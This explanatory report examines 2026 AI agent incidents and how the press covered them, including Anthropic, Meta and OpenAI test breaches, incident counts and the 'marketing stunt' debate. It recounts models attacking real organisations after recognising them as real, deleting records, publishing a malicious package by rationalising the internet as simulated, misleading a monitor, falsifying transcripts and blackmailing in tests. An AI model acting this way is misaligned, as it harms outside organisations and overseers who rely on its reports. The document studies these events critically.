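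The security company Wiz soon found that outsiders could read and alter the site's database. The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners. The site had no way of checking whether an account belonged to an AI, so a person could post as an agent with a simple command. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, looked into three popular screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to people who were promoting messaging products for agents and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. His findings are more credible because genuine evidence of agents plotting would have supported his employer's campaign.

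*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents, wakes them at regular intervals, and a person's prompting disturbs that rhythm. Li traced six viral phenomena to their sources and found none that had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human intervention, one showed a mixed pattern, and two had too few posts to judge. The method probably misses some human influence, because an agent can follow its owner's prewritten instructions on a regular schedule.

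Excited reports about Moltbook therefore overstated the agents' independence and drew attention away from a more ordinary danger. An outsider with the access that Wiz found could have taken over agents' accounts and planted instructions in posts that other agents would read. Some of those agents had access to their owners' email and files.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the dispute was about a model's hacking ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing this ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. That is a good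 reason for secrecy, but a company that was exaggerating could have given the same reason.

Some reports focused on an escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) described how the model got out of a restricted environment, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. The article explains that the testers had instructed the model to try to escape, but the headline leaves this out. Because the escape was assigned, it shows skill but isn't evidence of disobedience. The article also mentions that the model published details of its actions online. Anthropic's system card says nobody had asked for that, so a headline about unwanted behaviour should have focused on the publication instead.

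Outside tests partly supported the claims about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. However, the network had no human defenders. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, showed that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had given them the relevant code, and much of the difficulty lies in finding it in a large program.

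Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic's announcement thus had substance, but the evidence was weaker for its more famous claim, the discovery of thousands of flaws, than for its claim about turning a known flaw into a working attack.

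### The breaches Anthropic found in its own tests

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on 30 July. Six of the 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, had provided the test environments. In each test, a model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

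Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

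Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code. Registering required an email address, and the model first tried and failed to find money for a phone number, which it thought it needed to get one. It eventually found a free email service that worked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

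Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the internet it could see must be a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the breaches, so the public might never have learned of them if the company had not gone looking. There is some outside confirmation of the PyPI case. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, reported that a researcher, Boyd, had correctly identified the package as "mlflow-ui" in a document apparently written in early August.

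### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It said the models had attacked real companies because they treated the information in their instructions as true. The company also expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped on its own.

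Anthropic withdrew much of this within six weeks. On 31 August, it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It published the evidence on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

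Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the PyPI run, edited the evidence in front of it and checked whether it acted differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and called this biased reasoning. It called the other fault recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

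The newest model stopped the attack, but this may have been luck. When the researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually continued.

The September assessment also listed bulk downloads of user data and deleted records among the results of the Opus 4.7 attack. The July post had not mentioned any deletion. The assessment added a fourth breach that the first search had missed, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, which turned up all four known breaches again and no other case as severe. Claude did the detailed reading in that search, which is a weakness because a model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI breach because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

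Summerfield and colleagues had warned against reading too much into what models write. Anthropic made that mistake in July, though its interpretation made the model look innocent. The September experiments, which deliberately changed the evidence, are better science. They are still a company's tests of its own products, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

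In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport compares agents like these to a dog with a weed trimmer strapped to it. If the dog damages cars, whoever attached the trimmer is at fault. That is a fair criticism of the people who left the internet connection open and did not watch the tests. The analogy is less helpful for understanding Mythos 5, which correctly wrote that the action would be wrong on the real internet and then took it anyway.

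### Meta and the testing firm

Meta has explained far less. On 5 August it confirmed that a mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The technology news site The Information, which Fortune (2026) credited with breaking the story, cited sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective but does not appear to have published one, so outsiders cannot tell whether its model recognised that the target was real, the point on which Anthropic had to change its account.

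In Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that the companies' "conveniently finding the exact same problem" meant either a stunt or inattention. A simpler explanation for the coincidence is that the companies used the same testing firm, Irregular. OpenAI, too, had reported on 4 August that its models had reached the internet in an Irregular test. All of the companies can still fairly be accused of inattention.

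Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the problem to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real web address. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's three July cases came from three different scenarios and only one involved a shared name. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward objected that break-ins with the same cause are still separate break-ins, and that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's post.

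Irregular also wrote that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic originally counted six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These rates are easy to misread because they depend heavily on the test. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute told The Record that it had found no resulting harm.

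### Escapes that nobody had reported

Much of the coverage grouped these breaches with OpenAI's, although OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get online and the others had used a connection that somebody left open. MLex's *Anthropic says Claude hacked three online systems in cyber-testing incidents* (2026) summarised Anthropic as saying that its models had "escaped" three times and "gone rogue", but Anthropic's post does not use the word "rogue" and states that Claude never deliberately tried to escape. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) had Meta "admit" in its headline that its model "went rogue", while the statement Meta gave to Reuters described an exploited vulnerability and a configuration error. Goncalves De Oliviera set out to question the rogue narrative in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, but still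 asked in a heading how the models had escaped.

Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator from Delaware, also repeated the error in a letter to Meta about the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access across several test environments. Meta's and Anthropic's models had not needed any effort to get that access. She still asked good questions about how the misconfiguration had happened, whether the task had been solvable, who had approved the reduced safeguards and whether anyone had watched the tests as they ran.

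Other statements understated the events. Irregular said there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This is accurate, but the model had still entered a company's database using simple techniques. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explained the breaches by saying the environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". Anthropic had held roughly that position in July, but abandoned it in the assessment the article was covering.

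Some outlets reported the events plainly on the day. The headline of Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, gave the source, the act and the setting. Reuters explained within a few sentences that configuration errors had let Anthropic's and Meta's models online, whereas OpenAI's agent had broken through.

### Sound and unsound reports

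The sound reports rested on evidence that people other than the source could check, such as a victim, a published package or a repeatable test. They also described how the people in charge had set up the situation, including whether a scene was fictional or the testers had told the system to escape. Explanations of why a system had acted as it did needed the most correction, even when they came from the developer, so a careful first report would attribute them and treat them as unsettled.

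| Case | What alarming reports claimed | What the record supports | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook chatbots, 2017 | Bots invented a secret language and engineers shut them down | Bots drifted from English and researchers changed the training | Overstated, though the published paper was available |
| Air Force drone, 2023 | A drone killed its operator in a simulation | An officer described a thought experiment | False; it rested on one speaker |
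| Claude Opus 4 blackmail, 2025 | A model blackmails engineers to avoid replacement | Many models did so in fictional scenes with few other options | Accurate on the behaviour, but some headlines omitted the fiction |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Agents founded a religion and plotted against people | People could pose as agents, and no viral episode clearly began with an autonomous one | Overstated the agents' independence and neglected the security hole |
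| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A model escaped and could find flaws everywhere | Testers ordered the escape; the gain in exploiting flaws was real, the gain in finding them unclear | Partly sound; outsiders could check only some of it |
| Anthropic and Meta breaches, 2026 | Models escaped and went rogue | Models broke into real organisations through a connection left open by mistake | Right about the break-ins, wrong about the escapes, and sometimes too quick to excuse the models |

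## Counts of AI incidents and what they measure

The cases described so far show that AI agents sometimes do serious things nobody asked for, but they don't show whether this is becoming more common. In 2026 many news reports said it was, citing fast-growing lists of incidents. A list can grow because agents misbehave more often, because people use them more, or because people are quicker to notice and report misbehaviour, and all three can happen at once.

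### Lists built from the news

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn largely from press reports, took its idea of an incident from aviation. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. US law requires aviation companies to report incidents, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, but AI companies have no comparable general duty. The database therefore depends heavily on what journalists find and choose to write about.

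The database also covers much more than agents. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The database's total includes many such cases in which a person misused a tool, so it is not a count of AI systems going rogue.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated list. It uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The two lists give very different counts. When Cybersecurity Law Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* compared them, the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents, and the OECD's monitor was adding about 330 a month.

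Lists like these are a poor check on whether the press exaggerates, because more coverage produces more entries. In March 2026, for example, a British research centre published a tally of AI misbehaviour, and the OECD's monitor logged the newspaper coverage of it as a separate AI incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). In one of the articles filed there, the Greek site in.gr wrote in its headline that the robots are rebelling. In August the centre's July figures made news, and the monitor created another entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

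Two extra entries hardly change the total, but they show that the software is poor at distinguishing events from articles about statistics. It also labels articles inconsistently, classing most of the March articles as reports of actual harm and one as a warning of possible harm, although all were about the same study.

### "Scheming in the wild"

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that news-based lists over-represent events that are novel, emotive or deadly and miss technical ones. So they looked for cases on the social network X instead, where people post screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

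The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts published between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read those posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Only 895 scored 5 or more. After they merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained.

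The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. Scheming has to be covert, but the count can also include an agent that openly ignores an instruction. About three quarters of the incidents (516) received the minimum score of 5. That score requires clear evidence of suspicious behaviour for which a mundane explanation is less plausible, but it allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. No incident scored 9. The only one that scored 8 involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected the code.

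Most of the harm was limited or easy to repair. Some agents deleted databases or years of files, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues say poor understanding of instructions may explain these cases better than scheming does.

To check the scoring, the researchers compared the model's ratings of 52 posts with those of two people. The model agreed with the human consensus slightly more closely than the two people agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model can score posts like those 52, which the researchers had picked to include examples of each behaviour. But fewer than one post in 200 qualified in the full collection, so even rare mistakes could account for a large share of the reports. If the model wrongly passed one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 reports would be false, and a test on 52 posts would probably not reveal it.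 Some screenshots may also be fake, although the researchers told the model to mark down implausible ones.

Even so, the study counts against the claim that AI companies invent such behaviour to promote themselves, because its evidence came from public posts, many of them by users complaining that an agent had deleted their work or lied to them about it.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The whole period was five months, though some reports said six.

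The researchers compared this rise with the growth of two other groups of posts. Posts that passed the first screening, a rough measure of how much people discuss AI scheming, increased 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold. More discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, unless people also became better at posting convincing evidence, which the researchers consider possible.

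Neither comparison measures how much people were using agents. Several companies released models better suited to agent work during those months, and OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents on Moltbook, came out in November. If agent use grew fivefold, incidents would have risen about as much even if agents behaved no differently. The increase was highly statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't identify the cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more agents, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain the increase, and that their method cannot reliably track how inclined models are to scheme.

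Press coverage left out much of that caution. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) described "a fivefold increase in misconduct". The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* credited the study with finding a rising tendency, which its authors say they cannot measure. The article also gave the number of transcripts as over 18,000, about a tenth of the real figure. The paper is partly responsible, because the claim that "scheming-related incidents are increasing sharply" appears in its discussion section well before the explanation of why the count might mislead.

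### July's "record"

The centre now runs the project continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) wrote of systems "escaping users' control", and PhoneArena's *Rogue AI is out of control* (2026) said UK regulators were calling for emergency measures. The centre that produced the figures is a research organisation, and it was asking companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

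July was probably not a record. The original study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, about ten a day, the same as in July. On those numbers, reports fell during the spring and then recovered. But the observatory regards the latest two months as the highest so far, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian report, so it may have changed its method or revised its earlier figures. Either way, the two sets of numbers should not be combined into one trend.

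The Hugging Face break-in also became news in July, and people who had just read about it may have been more inclined to post about their own agents. Daily counts would help test this. A jump after OpenAI's admission on 21 July would suggest that the news prompted more posts, while a rise that began earlier would need another explanation. The original study's rules exclude tests, so the break-in itself probably would not have counted.

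InternetUA also reports that the share of incidents with more serious consequences grew. This is more worrying than growth in the total, because heavier use alone would raise mild and serious cases in proportion. But the share could also have grown because users gave agents access to more important files and accounts, or became more likely to post about dramatic cases.

Attention can also raise a count by uncovering real events. Publicity about OpenAI's agents prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, as the software developer Fowler (2026) notes in *Fragments*, and the breaches it found had already happened. In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an independent researcher was looking for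 similar sites within hours and that volunteers have kept finding them. Such discoveries suggest that earlier counts were too low, but they do not show that agents became worse when the evidence was found.

### METR's catalogue

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, keeps a smaller and more carefully graded list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR rates each case on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists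 people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

Twenty-five cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

That condition matters because OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitor on the July tests. The conclusion also partly reflects how METR found the cases. Somebody had caught and described every one, so an agent that evaded monitoring would be unlikely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Its August investigation later found agents at OpenAI falsifying parts of their transcripts, which is a reason not to extend the reassuring result beyond these 44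 cases.

The list is even less suitable for comparing companies. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, and two came anonymously from companies. Of the 24 it found in public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail for METR to use, so its higher count doesn't show that its models behave worse than other companies' models. A company could also lower its count by publishing less. The list doesn't measure how often agents misbehave either, because METR's tests had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it included the ones it found most interesting.

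### How a count can rise while the rate falls

A rising count of incidents is weak evidence of how agents behave, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a session is one agent working on one task.

| Invented figures | First month | Later month | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 100 million | 10 times |
| Incidents per million sessions | 50 | 20 | 0.4 times |
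| Actual incidents | 500 | 2,000 | 4 times |
| Share of incidents that users report | 10% | 12.5% | 1.25 times |
| Reports | 50 | 250 | 5 times |

The number of reports is the number of sessions multiplied by the incident rate and by the share of incidents reported, so the changes multiply too: 10 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 5. An agent in the later month is 60% less likely to misbehave in any one session, but because reports have risen fivefold, a headline might say that agents are increasingly out of control.

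The same rise from 50 to 250 reported incidents could also mean that agents misbehaved more often. If the number of sessions had only doubled and users had reported the same share of incidents, agents would have misbehaved two and a half times as often per session. Readers who have only the two counts can't tell whether agents misbehaved more often.

A falling rate would not make the alarm baseless, either. Actual incidents in the table have quadrupled, and a lower rate does not reduce the harm to the people who lost files. The rate is the right figure for judging whether the technology is becoming more reliable, while the total shows how much damage society has to deal with.

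### The missing denominator

Aviation safety bodies solved part of this problem by dividing accidents by hours flown, so more flying does not by itself raise the figure. The US Helicopter Safety Team's *USHST Monthly Safety Report for July 2026* (2026) gives 0.81 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2018–2022 and 0.47 in 2021–2025 for helicopter flights under the general US operating rules. Some aviation data is more limited. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, says its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed. Posts on X also can show where risk is concentrated but can't measure how much it has changed.

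*We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed calculating a "scheming base rate", the share of all recorded agent runs in which scheming occurs. Outsiders can't calculate this rate from screenshots, because nobody posts the millions of runs in which nothing odd happened. AI companies hold the logs of many of those runs.

The incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's break-ins came to about one in 23,500 hacking tests, but the four breaches in its later search of 481 million transcripts come to about one in 120 million. Neither rate measures the risk to a business of running an agent on its servers. Counting by session is also misleading, because an agent that works for three days has far more chances to misbehave than one that answers an email. Incidents per hour of agent work would be a fairer measure, with separate rates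 for agents that can reach the internet or change important files.

Companies would also have to apply the same detection method to old and new logs, because a better monitor would otherwise make the agents look worse. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes by late September. That number is far larger than any public list of agent misbehaviour, but it can't give a rate without a total to divide it by.

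Researchers could test the headlines about a "rising tendency" if they had independently checked rates for incidents of a given severity. The headlines would be right if incidents per hour of comparable agent work had increased. If that rate had stayed flat or fallen while reports multiplied, the increase in reports would have come from heavier use or closer attention, and the claim that agents were becoming more disobedient would be hype, even if every incident was real.

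## Whether alarming incidents serve as advertising

An incident can be real and still bring in business for the company that caused it. Critics who think so usually argue that a system capable of serious damage must be powerful, and that investors and customers pay for power. They conclude that a frightening story about a company's model is worth money to the company, which therefore has a reason to describe its own failures with awe.

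The AI and Academia blog post *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* points to signs of advertising in OpenAI's July statement. OpenAI called the event "unprecedented", wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and included a third party's chart with OpenAI's software at the top. The post also suggests that the event might help OpenAI because it makes business owners and security staff nervous.

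A dangerous incident is weak evidence that a model is powerful. An agent that deletes a customer's database does serious damage, but this gives nobody a reason to buy it. Even the Hugging Face break-in is imperfect proof of the model's power. Willison (2026) quotes Alderson's observation that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code as part of its business, which gives attackers more openings than many other services do. Customers also want more than power. A bank might like a model that can find flaws in its software, but not if the model might also break into its suppliers' systems.

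The suspicion that alarm about AI serves as advertising predates today's agents. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses critics who said that Elon Musk warned about AI to increase sales. It replies that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the charge. That makes it less likely that he invented the worry to sell products, but a sincere warning can also increase sales. Axbom (2023) relayed the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that AI companies were spending tens of billions of dollars and had to keep persuading new investors that a multi-trillion-dollar payoff was coming. Doctorow thought that stories about AI safety helped them do it, and he called the industry "utterly dependent on criti-hype".

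### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, whom Vice introduces as a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay about technology criticism. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) summarises it as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around a technology. The warning only makes sense if the product works as advertised, so everyone who repeats the warning also repeats the advertised claims.

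The same paper gives an example from the European Union's AI Act. Campaigners wanted to ban "emotion AI", software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Early drafts focused on mass emotional manipulation, which assumed the software worked remarkably well. Later lobbying shifted the focus to harms the software was actually causing. The campaigners still wanted a ban, but they could now argue for it without accepting the sellers' claims.

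Vinsel used the term for critics. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a similar point about protesters, arguing that even well-meant resistance can support the "threat" story that technology leaders use to inflate their products' market value. Others now apply Vinsel's term to companies that warn about their own products, which stretches its meaning somewhat.

The term "criti-hype" is useful only once somebody has shown that the claimed capability is exaggerated. A warning that a model might break into companies is criti-hype if the model cannot do so, but accurate if it has just broken into one. After July, the charge fits some reactions better than others. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI said the breach demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI and called again for an international ban. That claim about superintelligence goes well beyond what the agents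 did, but a warning that such agents can attack companies does not.

### An apology that "doubles as an advertisement"

Klonick (2026), a law professor at St. John's University, makes the most careful case against OpenAI in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*. She writes that "the apology doubles as an advertisement" because, by her reading, OpenAI attributed the break-in to models so capable and persistent that they fought their way out, rather than to negligence or a badly configured sandbox.

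Klonick gives several reasons besides the wording. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its "trusted access" programme, which made the victim a customer for the defensive skills of the models that had attacked it. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick also sees a pattern in which AI executives have signed open letters about extinction while racing to build the technology, and their companies announce safety frameworks alongside new products.

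Klonick says the breach was real and that OpenAI then told the story in the way that suited it best. She explicitly does not accuse the company of arranging the breach for publicity.

The later record partly supports her. The July statement made OpenAI look better by omitting the earlier breakouts and missed warnings. But OpenAI published it only a day after connecting its models to the break-in, so some of the omissions may reflect haste or incomplete knowledge. OpenAI would also have had little reason to mention the reduced refusals in an advertisement, and it published the most embarrassing facts itself in August.

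The trusted access programme can also be seen as both a sensible remedy and a sale. Hugging Face had complained that the safety restrictions on leading commercial models kept it from using them to analyse the attack, and the programme gives it access to models without that obstacle. Heather Ceylan of Box, quoted by Straight Arrow, said OpenAI had gained a "marquee reference customer", a well-known client to show to others.

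Klonick overstates her case when she concludes that the models got out because someone left the door open. That describes Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, but OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, so both the company's carelessness and the models' skill help explain that incident.

### Bode's harsher version

The newsletter writer Karl Bode is much less restrained. In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, he calls most stories about AI escaping human control self-serving marketing from unreliable narrators. He thinks executives like these stories because they make software seem more capable than it is, distance executives from the harm their products do, and help justify high company valuations. He says the stories also draw attention away from attacks on labour, environmental and corporate oversight laws, and frighten lawmakers into passing bills that the companies' own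 lawyers wrote.

Bode nevertheless accepts that the Hugging Face intrusion happened and calls it the first fully autonomous AI hack. He puts "accidentally" in quotation marks when he describes OpenAI's failure to secure its software, which hints that the failure was staged, but he doesn't argue that it was.

A list of motives does not show that anyone acted on them, and some of these motives conflict. An executive who says the model acted by itself may escape some blame, but he also tells customers that he cannot control what he sells. Bode also says that only the chipmaker Nvidia is making money in the business, but by September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cited two consecutive profitable quarters at Anthropic.

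Bode is more persuasive when he questions how skilful the agents were. He cites an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that they took inefficient routes, repeated actions they had already completed and produced many incoherent commands. Readers of OpenAI's first statement would hardly have expected that. Still, the agents gained administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters, so their clumsiness makes them somewhat less impressive but not much less dangerous.

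### Replies to the stunt claim

In the best-known reply to the advertising claim, Zvi Mowshowitz headed a section of *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* with the statement that the attack was not a marketing pitch, "you morons". The phrase echoes a post by the AI safety educator Rob Miles, which Weiß (2026) reproduces in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*. Miles argued that no company advertises by announcing that its product sometimes gets out of control and commits felonies.

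Weiß also reproduces a more useful argument by a user called jd_pressman, which is that anyone who believes the attack was a stunt has to defend one of two explanations, both of them possible. Either the two companies staged it together and Hugging Face lied to the police, or OpenAI attacked without Hugging Face's knowledge and thought it good business to give another company grounds for a criminal complaint.

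Casey Newton of Platformer calls the stunt claim "ridiculous" for similar reasons and compares it to the climate denier's complaint that scientists are in it for the money. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that has long urged the public to take AI risks seriously. That connection is relevant, but the facts he relies on come from other sources.

Newton is less convincing about what he calls the "slightly stronger version", that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of ability. He doubts that any benefit would outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control. That risk is a good reason not to cause such a failure, but it doesn't refute Klonick's argument. Once a failure has happened, the company has already suffered the damage and risks little more by describing it in a flattering way.

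Another of Newton's observations weakens her argument more. In its safety policy, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has set out adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A company that boasts about such a model invites people to ask why it hasn't stopped developing it, and safety experts asked this in July. OpenAI did not answer when Newton asked whether the model qualified.

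OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that the company had paused training after the Hugging Face incident. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argues that OpenAI would not invent an incident that made it do something so costly. He adds that this assumes Altman was telling the full truth, and he promises to admit his mistake if it turns out that OpenAI had to rearrange its computers anyway. Altman did not say whether the pause covered one model or all of them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it cost.

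Alexander notes that the victim, Hugging Face, also had a commercial interest in the story. Its business benefits when people use openly downloadable models, and its chief executive shared posts crediting a Chinese model of that kind with a "heroic stand". The model's actual role was to help analyse the attack afterwards. If a flattering account proved that a company had staged an incident, Hugging Face would be as guilty as OpenAI.

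Some people with good reason to distrust AI companies also took the event seriously. Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people "aren't wrong to be concerned". His agreement counts for more than agreement from someone who had been predicting such an attack for years.

### What the police report can and cannot show

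Defenders of the coverage often point out that Hugging Face went public first and reported the intrusion to the police. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this proves. Suppose that either the companies staged the attack, or it was real and OpenAI described it flatteringly, or it was real and OpenAI described it plainly. Before looking at any evidence, a reader gives staging a 10% chance and each of the other two possibilities 45%.

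| Illustrative figures | Staged | Real, flattering account | Real, plain account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Chance that the victim would publish first and call the police | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Probability after learning that it did | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Chance of an awed first statement that omits earlier failures | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Probability after reading such a statement | 0.9% | 79.3% | 19.8% |

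The Bayes factor is how many times as likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation as under another. In the example, the victim's behaviour has a 40% chance if the attack was real and a 2% chance if it was staged, so the Bayes factor is 20. Multiplying the initial odds of 9 to 1 that the attack was real by 20 gives 180 to 1. The probability that it was staged therefore falls from 10% to about half a percent.

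The same evidence does not change the relative probability of the other two possibilities, that OpenAI's account is flattering or that it is plain. Hugging Face acted before it knew who had attacked it, so its behaviour could not depend on how OpenAI would later describe the event. The evidence is 40% likely under either possibility, so the Bayes factor between them is 1.

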